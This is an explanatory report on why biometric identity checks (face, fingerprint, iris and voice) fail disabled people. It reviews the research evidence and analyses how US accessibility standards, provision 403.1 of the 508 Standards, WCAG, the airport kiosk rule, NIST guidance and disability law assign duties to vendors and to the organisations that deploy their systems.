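# Enforcing accessibility requirements for biometric systems built by for-profit vendors

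## How do biometric systems shut disabled people out?

A biometric system recognises a person, or confirms a claimed identity, from a bodily or behavioural trait such as the face, fingerprint, iris or voice. Police use these systems to search for suspects, but most people encounter them when they unlock a phone, open a bank account, cross a border or claim a benefit, and want the system to work. The systems don't work for some disabled people, who then lose access to whatever the system controls.

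Private companies (vendors) build most biometric systems, but disability law in the United States places most of its duties on the agencies, employers and businesses that use them (deployers). Who, then, can make a vendor's product usable by disabled people, and how? Purchasing rules, lawsuits, fraud claims and public tests each put pressure on a different party.

At enrolment, a biometric system captures a person's trait and stores a numerical summary of it, known as a template. Later it captures a fresh sample, computes how similar the sample is to the template, and accepts the person if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, in which the system accepts a stranger, but increases false rejections, in which it turns away a genuine user. Operators choose the threshold according to how much they value security over convenience.

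Early face recognition relied on features that engineers picked by hand and was too inaccurate for governments, which typically want fewer than 5% false rejections with false matches at 0.1% or lower. With neural networks, modern systems can keep false rejections below 1% and false matches below 0.0001% on images like those governments use, according to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), although demographics and image quality still affect the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* also rates modern systems as potentially very accurate in cooperative uses such as phone unlocking and passport checks, but notes more errors on some groups, including older people. The technology therefore now works in general, but as Brown (2026) points out in *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail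 an accessibility test*, high accuracy does not help people who cannot provide a usable sample or who cannot recover on their own after a failure.

### The steps of a check

An identity check at a kiosk or on a phone has roughly six steps, and matching is only the fifth.

The user first has to reach the device and act within the time it allows. The camera may be mounted too high for a wheelchair user. *Areas of Strategic Visibility* (Mankoff, Kasnitz and colleagues, 2021), a position statement on disability and biometrics, also describes time limits that are too short for people who move slowly, such as when a door locks again before they reach it.

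The system then gives instructions, usually on a screen, such as "centre your face in the oval", "move closer" or "hold the passport flat". A blind person can't see the oval. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, a study of blind and low-vision people who use US government services, Oommen and Sharma (2026) list taking a selfie and photographing an identity document among the tasks these users find hard to complete alone.

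Third, the user gives a sample. Someone with a tremor may not hold still long enough, and someone without hands has no fingerprint. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) gives skin conditions and worn ridges as further reasons why fingerprint login does not suit everybody. A problem at the first capture results in a failure to enrol, and the person never gets into the system.

Many remote systems next run a liveness check to test that a real person is present rather than a photograph, a mask or a deepfake. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) distinguishes active checks, which require the user to blink, smile or turn their head, from passive ones, which analyse depth, skin texture or reflected light. People with facial paralysis or eye injuries may be unable to pass active checks. Survivors of acid attacks in India challenged a blink test in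 the country's Supreme Court because of such eye injuries.

The system then compares the new sample with the stored one, but illness or surgery may have changed the trait in the meantime. *What If My Face Gets Scanned Without Consent* (2026), a study of older adults and biometric payment, gives the example of heart failure, in which water retention can alter both the face and the fingertips.

The last step is recovery, when people the system has refused need another way to reach the same service, such as a PIN, a code sent to a phone or a visit in person. These fallbacks can fail too. *2FA* (2025), which covers codes used as a second login step, describes trouble for blind people who must carry a number from one device to another, people who lack the fine motor control to enter it, and people with impaired memory or attention. *How Blind and Low-Vision Users Manage Their Passwords* (2025)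 reports that earlier research has found no fully accessible login method. People may also have more than one impairment. One respondent to *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community*, a 2024 survey by the campaign group Face Equality International, had given up on face checks for banking, could not use fingerprint recognition either, and dreaded the day when the bank would accept nothing else.

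### Three faults that look alike

Those six steps can go wrong in three quite different ways, and each calls for a different repair.

One barrier is an inaccessible interface, which is separate from any difficulty reading the person's face or finger. The instructions may appear only as text or pictures, the time limit may be too short, or the screen may be out of reach. Designers already know most of the remedies, such as spoken guidance, adjustable height and more time. Mankoff and colleagues doubt that any single design can suit everyone, much as no single toilet height suits all wheelchair users, and they ask for systems that adapt to the person. They also warn against building a separate system for disabled people, because an operator may update the main system but not the separate one.

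Biometric systems can also shut people out by rejecting their samples. The software may require open eyes, a frontal pose, a certain sharpness or a blink, and it stops if the image doesn't meet the requirement. One Pixel 9 owner in the Face Equality International survey could not finish setting up face unlock because the phone kept displaying an instruction to tilt the head up. The owner, who had a small, receding jaw, used a thumbprint or a code instead. As Che points out, the phone never reached the stage of recognising or misidentifying anyone. A better matching algorithm would have made no difference, but a looser capture rule or a different liveness check might have helped.

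The remaining fault is a matching error, where the system compares two usable samples and gets the wrong result. This can be a false rejection, which locks out the genuine user, or a false match, which lets somebody else in and leaves a disabled user's account less secure without that user noticing. Mankoff and colleagues describe how a false match could happen. An algorithm may learn to recognise the disability instead of the individual, so that people with similar impairments can open each other's accounts. More varied training data, a different threshold or a fresh enrolment may help with matching errors, but clearer instructions will not.

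Users can find it very hard to tell these faults apart, since all of them may end in the same request to try again. Several people in the Face Equality International survey did not know whether the software had failed to read their face or had broken down. One fault can also cause another. A blind person who gets no spoken guidance may hold the phone at a bad angle, and the software then rejects the poor image. A log of that session would record a bad sample, even though the interface caused the problem.

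### From the vendor to the person at the counter

A user who fails a biometric check usually deals with an organisation that did not build the system. The vendor writes the matching and liveness software and decides what counts as an acceptable image. An integrator may then combine that software with a camera, kiosk or app, often along with other companies' components. The deployer decides where to use the product, how strict the check should be and what happens to people who fail. One company can fill two of these roles.

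Border control shows how vendors, kiosk designers and governments divide the work. IDEMIA (2024), a large biometrics vendor, says in a paper on face recognition for travel that it assists more than 30 governments. Under the European Union's Entry/Exit System, travellers from outside the bloc must enrol on their first visit. A member state can have them begin at a self-service kiosk, which scans the passport, four fingerprints and the face, and finish at a staffed counter. If a traveller with a facial difference gets stuck at the kiosk, the vendor's capture rules may be to blame. The kiosk's designer probably determined the height of the camera. The government decides whether an officer with the authority to wave the traveller on is standing nearby.

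Banking offers a clearer example because the face and the phone stay the same. A participant in the Face Equality International survey generally had no trouble with banking apps that accepted Apple's Face ID, the phone's own face unlock. Then one bank required customers to set up biometric authentication with its own system, which could not recognise the participant, who was left unable to make transfers. The problem came from the deployer's choice of product, and the bank could have avoided it without changing any matching code. The bank may have had a reasonable motive, since, as Che notes, a bank that opens accounts remotely wants its own evidence that the customer is present. Another participant, locked out by a different bank, regained access only after the bank's head office disabled the face check.

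Sometimes more parties are involved. One person in the survey had a job offer that depended on a criminal-record check, and the identity apps for that check would not accept the applicant's face as real. Because the employer required the check but an app company performed it, the applicant had no obvious party to complain to. A deployer can usually offer a fallback but can seldom see or change the matching software, while the vendor can change the software but does not control how the deployer serves people. A legal duty on only one of them will therefore miss part of the problem.

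### What researchers have measured

Wrong matches are the easiest of the three faults to study, because a researcher needs only a collection of recordings or images and some software. Studying capture and interface problems requires testing real devices with disabled people, and there is less evidence about these problems.

*Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) lists conditions that might cause problems for face recognition, including Down syndrome, achondroplasia, cleft lip and palate, and blindness, which can affect both the eyes and the angle at which a person faces the camera. The paper presents these as hypotheses. Rathgeb, Ibsen and colleagues (2024) tested the one about Down syndrome in *Testing the Performance of Face Recognition for People with Down Syndrome*. They ran three open-source and two commercial algorithms on 1,058 images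 of 98 people with Down syndrome, taken from 69 YouTube videos. For comparison, they used two standard collections of faces, one of celebrities and one of people photographed under controlled conditions.

To keep false matches at 0.1%, the first commercial system needed a similarity threshold of 0.43 for the controlled photographs, 0.34 for the celebrities, and 0.81 for people with Down syndrome. All five algorithms needed a higher threshold for this last group. The software rated pairs of different people with Down syndrome as much more alike than pairs of other people, so an ordinary threshold would let more of them pass for one another.

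That is mainly a security failure, and it is less certain whether it also shuts people out. Rathgeb and colleagues did not report false rejection rates, because each person's images came from a single video and were bound to resemble each other. They did not expect more rejections at an ordinary threshold, and the software rated the images as no worse in quality than the others. But they expected that an operator who raised the threshold to restore security would reject more genuine users with Down syndrome. The study did not measure how large that increase would be. Every impostor pair in the Down syndrome set consisted of two people with the condition, so the result is weak evidence of how easily someone without it could get in.

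In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial services that guess age and gender on 400 images, half of them of people with Down syndrome. The services chose the right age range for only about half of the images in either group, but they mistook adults with Down syndrome for children more often than other adults. The work dates back to a 2023 conference, and both services may well have changed since. Still, a shop or website that used such a tool to keep minors out could turn away adults with Down syndrome, even if it never tried to identify them.

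*A Facial Recognition Mobile App for Patient Safety and Biometric Identification* describes a 2019 hospital trial in which an app recognised 31 of 32 inpatients, even after facial surgery. The one failure involved a compression bandage over the face. The trial was small and most of the patients were young children, but it suggests that facial recognition can still work after a person's face has changed.

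Studies of voice usually report an equal error rate, the error at the threshold where false rejections and false matches are equally common. A rate of zero is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Weise and colleagues, 2022), the largest of the older studies, drew on more than 3,800 speakers. Adults with dysarthria, difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech, had an equal error rate of 2.91%, against 3.12% for healthy adults, which is no significant difference. Some children with cleft lip and palate did worse than healthy children recorded with the same headset (7.82% against 5.72%), though a second group, recorded with another headset, did not. But for each group of adults, the team trained the software on 68 speakers and tested it on 17 others from the same group. This favoured disabled speakers,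 who would not have the same advantage with a commercial product trained mostly on healthy voices.

*Quantifying the effect of speech pathology on automatic and human speaker verification* (Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a person's voice changes, using recordings of the same people before and after surgery for mouth cancer. In one set of six speakers, mostly with advanced tumours, the equal error rate was 1.00% among recordings from before the operation. It rose to 6.35% when the comparisons included recordings from the first month after surgery, and was 3.50% with recordings from about six months after. In another six speakers, with early-stage tumours, it rose only from zero to 0.13%. Someone who enrols with a bank by voice and then has a major operation of this kind might find that the bank's phone line stops recognising them in the first month.

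The newest voice figures come from *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 speech models. It found equal error rates of 30 to 33% for speakers with dysarthria and 32% for control speakers in the same small collection. The recordings or the models must therefore account for most of the error, and five of the 12 models had no trained component for telling speakers apart. The paper also reports that much of its data is still unverified. Overall, the voice research suggests that an unusual voice is less of an obstacle than one that has changed since enrolment, though the evidence on changed voices comes from twelve people.

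The Face Equality International survey, the most direct source on capture problems, gathered 60 usable responses from adults with facial differences in eight countries. Among those who had tried passport e-gates, 58% said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never, including 12% who said never. With banking and other secure apps, 14% said the face check never worked and 21% said it worked every time. Phone unlocking was more reliable, with 8% saying it never worked and 62% saying it usually or always did.

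The survey is better read as a guide to what to test than as a measure of any product's failure rate. Respondents chose to take part, most likely because the subject mattered to them, and Face Equality International does not claim that they are representative. The survey also had no comparison group, and plenty of people with unremarkable faces have trouble with e-gates. Bad experiences seemed more common among people whose condition affects how their face moves, which would fit a problem with liveness checks, but the numbers were too small to confirm this. Some people who rated their own difference as barely noticeable also had trouble, so testers who recruit only people with severe disfigurements might miss part of the problem.

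Most figures on fingerprint systems come from research on ageing. *What If My Face Gets Scanned Without Consent* cites an earlier phone-based system with an equal error rate of 30.4 to 35.8% for older users, and another study that reached 95.7% accuracy with younger ones. The two studies used different measures, so the size of the gap means little. It is better established that fingerprint systems work less well for older people because image quality drops markedly from about the age of 70. Dry or damaged skin reduces it further.

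Iris recognition provides the clearest evidence that the weak point can be capturing the image rather than matching it. *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (2025) followed children over time and inspected the failed checks by hand. Most involved blur, eyelashes or hair in the way, or a partly closed eye, and children who failed in one session often succeeded in a later one. The study treats these conditions as temporary, and for most of the children they were. But a person whose eyelid always droops, or whose head never stops moving, would have the same problem at every session.

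The evidence on interfaces consists of accounts of people's difficulties, which can establish that a barrier exists and how it works, but not how many people encounter it. Oommen and Sharma interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people, 11 of them totally blind. They also analysed 219 Reddit posts, of which 52 were about login failures and 34 were about inaccessible verification. Rathgeb and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with a mobile banking app in which all the participants had multiple disabilities and struggled to present their faces in the way enrolment required.

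### When the biometric is the easier option

Biometrics can also make devices more accessible to some disabled people. Mankoff and colleagues point out that face unlock can spare someone who lacks the dexterity to type a passcode. Oommen and Sharma cite a survey of 325 blind and low-vision people in twelve countries who rated fingerprints as the most accessible and most trusted way to log in, and PINs as the least secure. A fingerprint reader that a user can find by touch has clear advantages over a touchscreen keypad.

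Blind users also have reason to want strong checks. The largest group of posts in Oommen and Sharma's collection, 91 of the 219, was about impersonation and fraud. A benefits agency that dropped its identity check would remove one barrier for blind users but expose them to theft.

Some designs partly avoid the conflict. Che describes two settings in Apple's Face ID. One lets a person who cannot turn their head enrol while holding still. The other removes the requirement to look at the screen with open eyes. The first may narrow the range of angles at which the phone works, and the second may remove a safeguard, but the owner can decide whether to accept these drawbacks. An applicant at a bank or a benefits office rarely has such a choice unless the deployer provides one, so much depends on whether applicants can use something other than the biometric.

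### How an average hides the people who fail

A vendor that wants to show its product works will normally give an overall error rate. Here is an invented example of what that rate can conceal. A face check has 10,000 users. For 200 of them (2%), who have some facial difference, it fails 30% of the time. For the other 9,800 it fails 1% of the time. If everyone tries once, it rejects 60 people from the small group and 98 from the large one, or 158 in all:

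0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1% = 0.60% + 0.98% = 1.58%

Each of the 200 is thirty times as likely to be rejected as the other users, and together they account for 38% of all rejections. A buyer who sees only the overall rejection rate of 1.58% will probably be satisfied. A second or third attempt won't necessarily help the 200. If failures were random, three attempts would reduce their rejection rate from 30% to 2.7%, but a scar or a drooping eyelid can cause the same failure each time.

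A low overall error rate can hide people for whom a system works badly. *Beyond the Voice* (2025) tested a way of verifying speakers from the movement of the mouth and got median equal error rates below 1% with its best model, but the same three people did badly with every model. All three were non-native speakers of English, though the study found that this alone could not explain their errors. The pattern was visible only when results were broken down by user, and commercial certificates seldom include such a breakdown. Che gives the example of iProov, a vendor whose liveness product earned a certificate in 2024 from FIDO, an industry alliance for login standards, with a false rejection rate of 0.14% in the laboratory. The certificate has no separate results for people with facial differences, so the product could work perfectly for them or hardly at all.

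The invented system could get much worse before anyone notices. If it rejects all 200 people every time, the overall false rejection rate rises to 2.98%, still well under the 5% that governments typically allow. If the 200 cannot enrol at all, the matching statistics exclude them, and the false rejection rate falls to 1%. The product will then appear to have improved, unless the vendor also reports failures to enrol, with separate figures for disabled users.

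## What do US accessibility standards require of biometrics?

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy, build and use information technology that disabled people can use. The U.S. Access Board, a federal agency, writes the technical rules (the 508 Standards) and revised them in 2017. Under provision 403.1 of the Board's *Revised 508 Standards and 255 Guidelines*, biometrics "shall not be the only means for user identification or control" unless a product offers at least two biometric options that use different biological characteristics.

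The rule requires a fallback, but it doesn't require a face check or fingerprint reader to work for any particular person. It also binds agencies rather than vendors. The U.S. Access Board's *Information and Communication Technology (ICT) Standards and Guidelines* (2017) explains that, even for agencies' purchases, the Standards take legal effect only when the council that writes federal purchasing rules adopts them. National security systems are exempt, and so is equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to a contract.

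### How a second biometric became an acceptable fallback

The original rule, reprinted in the U.S. Access Board's *Appendix D to Part 1194* (2000), required every kiosk or computer that used biometrics, without exception, to also offer an alternative that did not require the user to possess particular biological characteristics. The alternative could be a card or a PIN but not a second biometric, which would only replace one required characteristic with another.

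The U.S. Access Board's *Preamble to the Electronic and Information Technology Accessibility Standards (Section 508)* summarises the public comments on biometrics that the Board sought before issuing that rule. Commenters warned that requiring several kinds of biometric in one system could be prohibitively expensive. Most thought biometrics offered the best security. They also agreed that someone whose disability ruled out a particular biometric should get a non-biometric alternative, provided it did not compromise security. The Board left the choice of alternative to each agency, which could pick a cheaper one.

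The exception goes back to TEITAC, an advisory committee of 41 organisations that the Board set up to help rewrite the Standards. TEITAC (2008) proposed that the alternative could be either biometric or non-biometric. The committee reasoned that few people lack both fingerprints and retinas, so a system that accepts either will exclude fewer people than a system that accepts only one. It also wanted to allow for a future biometric that everybody has, and suggested blood circulation as a candidate.

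But TEITAC's draft also required agencies to provide another means of access for anyone who could not use the biometrics on offer. According to a note in the draft, this applied even to systems with several biometrics. A person with neither retinas nor fingers would need some other procedure, perhaps with physical assistance. The committee called multiple biometrics "only an interim step" and listed as a research question whether any two products on the market would together work for everyone.

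The Board was at first stricter than its committee. U.S. Access Board (2010) kept the requirement for a non-biometric alternative and considered also requiring a second, dissimilar biometric. A year later, the *ANPRM Draft ICT Standards & Guidelines* contained 403.1 in its present wording, with the exception but without TEITAC's condition. In its formal 2015 proposal, reproduced in Corada's *403.1 General (Section-by-Section Analysis)*, the Board credited the exception to the advisory committee and described the rest as "substantially unchanged" from the 2000 rule. That credit is only partly accurate, because the committee had wanted the second biometric together with a way in for people who could use neither. The Board's 2017 discussion of comments on the hardware chapter skips from provision 402 to 406 and does not discuss 403.

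The Board gave a reason in a 2015 advisory note, which appears in Corada's *Proposed Information and Communication Technology (ICT) Standards and Guidelines NPRM*. A person is more likely to have at least one of the characteristics a system accepts if those characteristics are dissimilar. Face and voice count as dissimilar, but a thumbprint and an index fingerprint do not.

How much a second biometric option helps depends on how often the same people are unable to use both. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of 100,000 users cannot use a face check and 2% cannot use a fingerprint reader. If the two problems were unrelated, 2% of 2%, or 40 people, could use neither. If a quarter of the people who cannot use the face check also cannot use the fingerprint reader, the number is 500. Impairments often occur together, so 40 is probably too low for any real population.

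The Board's reason also doesn't explain why a second biometric should be allowed to replace a PIN. The reason may be security, since people lend PINs and thieves guess them, and TEITAC presented multiple biometrics as a stopgap until non-biometric methods became part of security best practice. The reason can't be cost, because commenters had already said that extra biometrics were the expensive option.

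### Doors, kiosks and PIN pads

A federal office whose staff entrance opens only with a fingerprint violates 403.1. The agency could comply by adding a card reader, a PIN pad or a face reader, but not a separate thumb scanner. The agency might argue that a lock isn't information technology, because the definition covers equipment whose principal function is to handle electronic data and a lock's is to keep a door shut. That argument seems stronger for a self-contained lock than for a reader that checks prints against a central database. It is also unclear whether a guard who checks badges would count as the other means of identification, since the provision doesn't state that the alternative must be part of the product.

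Suppose the agency adds a face reader, and one employee has no usable fingerprints and a facial difference that the software rejects. The door satisfies 403.1 because it offers two different biometrics, but the employee still can't get in. The remaining protection is the U.S. Access Board's general requirement that an agency ensure disabled people can use all the functions of the agency's technology, directly or with assistive technology. The agency must also identify how users with disabilities will perform those functions. On a natural reading, these requirements cover the employee. But the vendor can still truthfully report that its product conforms to 403.1, and the agency has to notice and solve the problem.

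The fallback may itself be unusable. Imagine a kiosk with a fingerprint reader and a flat touchscreen PIN pad, and a blind user whose fingerprints have worn away. The kiosk again satisfies 403.1, which contains no test of whether a person can operate the alternative. Here, though, other provisions in the hardware chapter help:

- Each function needs at least one control that a user can find by touch without setting it off.
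- On a number pad, the 5 key must feel different from the rest.
- A closed machine with a display must generally provide speech output, though it may play tones instead of reading out a hidden PIN.
- Where the machine sets a time limit, it must warn the user by touch or sound as well as visually, and let the user ask for more time.

The flat pad fails the first of these, so the kiosk as a whole does not conform.

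The chapter limits the force needed to use controls such as keypads to five pounds and requires a mode that works with one hand, but neither rule helps someone who cannot touch the machine at all. TEITAC discussed a criterion for such people without reaching agreement, and U.S. Access Board staff included one in the 2010 draft, but the final Standards have none. A machine with a face reader and a well-made keypad could therefore meet every hardware rule and still be unusable for a person who is paralysed from the neck down and whose face the software rejects.

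The hardware provisions also don't plainly govern how high a camera sits, because a camera is neither a control nor a display. The chapter's height limits apply to operable parts, which the Standards define as hardware controls for activating, deactivating or adjusting a device. A separate rule requires displays to be visible from a point 40 inches above the floor.

### Does 403.1 apply to a selfie in a phone app?

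If a benefits agency has applicants take a selfie in a phone app, 403.1 may not apply. The provision is in Chapter 4 of the Standards, which covers hardware. Software falls under Chapter 5, and the U.S. Access Board confirms that this includes mobile apps. Chapter 5 covers matters such as compatibility with assistive technology but has no rule on biometrics. On the plain wording, an agency could make a selfie the only way to sign up through its app without breaching 403.1.

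One argument against the narrow reading is that a phone and its camera are hardware, and that the exception in 403.1 refers to information technology in general. But the phone usually belongs to the applicant, and the agency neither bought it nor controls it. The argument is stronger for phones that an agency issues to its staff. If the narrow reading is correct, 403.1 covers a vendor's software when it runs on a kiosk in the agency's lobby, but not when the same software runs on an applicant's phone.

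Probably no one intended this. TEITAC had put its biometrics provision among the general requirements for all technology, and the Board's 2010 draft did the same. The Board moved the provision to the hardware chapter in 2011, when it cut ten chapters to six. Federal Register (2011) presents that restructuring as a way to make the text shorter and easier to use. The 2000 rule also covered machines rather than programs, but it predates smartphone apps.

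### What WCAG adds

The Standards require the interface of any software to meet version 2.0 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) at its two lower levels, A and AA. A selfie app must, among other things, let a screen reader read out its buttons and written instructions, make text stand out from its background, and usually let the user extend a time limit. When a task takes several steps, all the software involved must conform, so an agency can't exempt the selfie module because a vendor built it.

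These rules address much of the interface problem, but not rejected samples or matching errors, because WCAG concerns what software presents to users and how they operate it. A clearly labelled "try again" button conforms even if some users see it every time. The U.S. Access Board acknowledged that WCAG 2.0 covers only web content and would leave a significant gap if it were the only rule for software. Chapter 5 is supposed to fill that gap, but not for biometrics.

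Newer versions of WCAG help only a little. WCAG 2.1, which Healthcare Law Insights describes as the baseline under the federal rule for state and local governments, requires that any function users operate by moving the device or their body also have an ordinary control, unless the movement is essential. A vendor would presumably claim this exception for a liveness check that requires users to turn their head. WCAG 2.2 restricts logins that depend on memory or on copying out a code, and a face or fingerprint check is one way to comply.

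### The functional performance criteria and facial difference

The 508 Standards also contain nine functional performance criteria, which are general tests of whether people with particular limitations can use a product. These criteria apply to any function that the hardware and software chapters do not address, which appears to include capturing a face in an app.

In 2010 the Board proposed that a product that met all the technical rules need not also meet these criteria. Commenters objected that such a product might still be inaccessible to disabled people, and in 2011, according to the Federal Register notice, the Board proposed to apply the criteria in every case. The final rule largely returned to the 2010 position. It applies the criteria only when the technical rules don't cover a function or when someone wants to use a different design from the one the rules prescribe. A vendor could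 therefore argue that the criteria don't apply to its app because WCAG and Chapter 5 already cover it.

If the criteria do apply, they would mean roughly the following for a biometric check. The examples do not come from the Standards.

| Criterion | Consequence for a biometric check |
|---|---|
| Without vision | One mode needs no sight, for instance spoken guidance on where to hold the phone |
| With limited vision | One mode works with limited vision, for instance through large, high-contrast prompts |
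| Without perception of colour | A green outline cannot be the only sign of a good capture |
| Without hearing | Spoken prompts also appear as text or vibration |
| With limited hearing | One mode works with limited hearing, for instance through louder prompts |
| Without speech | Voice recognition comes with a mode that needs no speech |
| With limited manipulation | One mode needs no fine motor control and no two manual actions at once |
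| With limited reach and strength | A fingerprint reader has a mode that works with limited reach and little force |
| With limited language, cognitive and learning abilities | The check has features that make it simpler, such as short instructions |

The speech criterion is the strongest for biometrics because it in effect requires an alternative to voice recognition, in both software and hardware. No criterion does the same for face or fingerprint recognition.

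None of the nine criteria covers facial difference either. Someone with facial paralysis may see, hear, speak and handle a phone without difficulty, so a selfie app could meet all nine and still reject them whenever it asks for a blink. TEITAC came closer, since it linked its biometrics provision to all disabilities that the loss of a relevant body part "or function" could cause, and blinking is a function. But the committee's examples concern people who have no fingers or eyes, while a person with a facial difference has a face that the software fails to read. The rule of 2000 avoided this problem wherever it applied, because it required a non-biometric alternative regardless of why a person needed one.

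### The airport kiosk rule

A separate Department of Transportation (DOT) rule, issued in 2013, covers airline websites and automated kiosks at US airports, such as check-in machines. Airlines and airports must make at least a quarter of the kiosks at each location accessible. The rule's biometrics provision closely resembles 403.1. An accessible kiosk may identify people by biometrics alone only if it offers at least two options that use different characteristics.

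According to DOT's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Air Travel*, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, opposed any requirement for more than one biometric option, arguing that a second device on every kiosk would cost too much. It recommended an alternative such as a PIN for people who could not use the biometric provided. DOT replied that a kiosk needed a second biometric only if it had no other method of identification, and that the provider could offer a PIN instead. DOT therefore kept its proposal, which it thought would give "virtually all" disabled people access at a reasonable cost.

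The department had the stronger argument on cost, since a kiosk provider could always avoid buying the second device. But ITI's suggestion of a PIN for everyone who cannot use the biometric would have served disabled passengers better than the rule the department adopted. It is close to what the Access Board had required in 2000, and it helps people who can give neither of two biometrics. The department gave no figures to support "virtually all". However, a PIN works only for someone who has set one up beforehand, so an occasional traveller at an unfamiliar kiosk would need something else, such as a booking code.

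### NIST's digital identity guidelines

When TEITAC was drafting its proposal in 2008, computer security professionals from an industry association argued that the Access Board should not specify solutions to security problems and should leave them to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards for government computing. NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, SP 800-63-4, revised in 2025, now include detailed rules on biometrics.

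The guidelines are written for federal agencies. They cover how an agency checks the identity of a new user of an online service and how that user later logs in. Identity companies follow them to sell to agencies, and other organisations can choose to adopt them.

They come closer than the 508 Standards to regulating how well a biometric works. They limit error rates and require independent testing of the algorithms used to check new users, including their performance across demographic groups. They also describe ways to verify a person remotely without an automated face comparison, which is important for the selfie app that 403.1 may not cover. At login, a biometric is accepted only together with a physical device, such as the user's own phone.

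Testing across demographic groups may not reveal problems for disabled people, because such tests usually compare people by age, sex and race or skin tone.

### No limit on failures for disabled users

The 508 Standards set numerical limits for many features. For example, a control may need no more than five pounds of force, a public loudspeaker must reach 65 decibels, and a light may flash no more than three times a second. The standards do not limit how often a biometric system may fail to enrol a person or falsely reject one. NIST does limit error rates, but an overall rate can hide how often a system fails disabled users. None of the 508 Standards, NIST's limits or the airport rule sets a maximum failure rate for disabled users.

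One reason is probably that 403.1 is much easier to check. TEITAC classed its version as a provision to test by inspection, which means someone looks at the product to see whether there is another way in. A failure limit would require large trials with disabled people. To be 95% confident that a face check fails fewer than 5% of people with facial paralysis, a tester would need to try it on 59 such people without a single failure. For a limit of 1%, the tester would need 299. The tester would have to repeat this for every other condition that might matter.

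The U.S. Access Board has also been wary of requirements that have no agreed method of measurement. It reports that in 2017 it dropped a rule on loudspeaker volume in noisy places after manufacturers criticised the rule as imprecise. It also declined to set a figure for the contrast of on-screen characters because the industry had no consensus method for measuring it. A limit on failures for disabled users would very likely meet the same objection. Without such a limit, a kiosk whose face check rejects every person with a facial difference conforms to 403.1 as long as it also has a PIN pad.

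## Does US disability law bind the vendor or the buyer?

US disability law mostly binds the buyer, which is usually responsible for the vendor's faults as well as its own. Two federal laws bind manufacturers, but they cover phones and other communications products. Since 2024, a federal court in California has let job applicants sue a software vendor as the agent of the employers that used its software.

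The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) has separate parts, called titles, for employers, governments and businesses.

| Law | Who owes the duty | Who can enforce it | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 508 | Federal agencies | Disabled users, by complaint to the agency or lawsuit | Court order |
| Section 504 | Federal agencies and organisations that receive federal money | Disabled users; the agency that gave the money | Court order; some damages from recipients, none from federal agencies |
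| ADA Title I | Employers with 15 or more staff, and their agents | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC); applicants and employees, after filing a charge with it | Court order, back pay; capped damages for some violations |
| ADA Title II | State and local governments | Disabled users; the Justice Department | Court order and legal fees; damages for deliberate discrimination |
| ADA Title III | Businesses open to the public | Disabled customers; the Justice Department | Court order and legal fees; damages only if the Justice Department sues |
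| Section 255 and the 2010 communications law | Makers of communications equipment and providers of services | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Changes to the product; fines |

### Federal agencies and federal money

Section 508, codified as *Electronic and Information Technology*, requires an agency to give disabled employees and disabled members of the public access to information comparable to the access others have. The technology industry appears in the statute only as a group for the Access Board to consult when it writes the standards.

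A disabled person must first complain to the agency at fault. For years it was unclear whether that person could then go to court. Joseph Orozco, a blind FBI analyst who could not use some of the bureau's software, sued, and in February 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Orozco v. Garland* that he could. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the ruling covers suits for a court order or a declaration of rights, but not for money. A Senate bill would have had the Access Board handle complaints instead, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

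The Congressional Research Service also describes an exception for when no product on the market fully meets the standards. An agency may then buy the product that best meets them and its own needs, provided it gives disabled people another way to get the information. So an agency could lawfully buy a face check that doesn't fully meet the standards. It would have to provide an alternative for everyone the check doesn't work for, and the vendor would have no obligation to them.

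Section 504 is broader, banning disability discrimination in anything a federal agency runs and in any programme that receives federal money, which includes most hospitals, universities and state agencies. A vendor doesn't become a recipient of federal assistance by selling to one, because the regulations exclude ordinary purchases from the definition of financial assistance. Section 504 therefore binds a hospital that uses federal funds to buy face checks, but not the company that sells them.

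The Supreme Court has limited the damages people can win under this law. A 1996 decision bars damages against federal agencies, and a 2022 decision bars damages for emotional distress against recipients of federal funds. The 2022 decision will hurt many people who fail biometric checks, since humiliation and lost time may be most of the harm they suffered.

### Requirements that screen people out

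The 508 Standards don't address failure rates, but the ADA and its regulations offer another way to challenge them. The rules for employers, governments and businesses differ slightly in wording, but all forbid requirements that screen out disabled people unless those requirements are necessary. A face check that turns away people with facial paralysis looks like such a requirement, whether the problem is in the instructions, the capture or the matching. A person who is turned away does not have to show that the software broke a technical rule.

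A deployer's need to stop fraud is a weak reason to refuse someone who offers to prove their identity in an equally secure way, though it is a reasonable answer to someone who wants no check at all. The deployer also cannot blame its supplier, because the same rules forbid discrimination through a contract with another party.

### The delayed rule on government websites and apps

In April 2024 the Justice Department adopted WCAG 2.1 level AA as the technical standard for websites and apps under Title II. The rule covers whatever a state or local government offers "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements". A city that requires residents to use a vendor's selfie app is therefore responsible for making sure the app's buttons, instructions and time limits meet the standard.

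Governments serving 50,000 people or more were supposed to comply by 24 April 2026. Four days earlier, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved the deadline to 26 April 2027. Smaller governments and special districts now have until 26 April 2028, a year later than before.

The department wrote that it had overestimated governments' staff and technology. It had expected software to do more of the repair work, but found that even generative AI could not yet reliably fix inaccessible content at scale. It also feared many lawsuits, and complained that the WCAG text links to explanatory pages that can change without notice, although the rule adopts a fixed version from 2018. Disability and accessibility groups had opposed any delay. One pointed out that the rule had already been considered for 14 years, which the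 department dismissed as irrelevant to whether governments could meet the dates.

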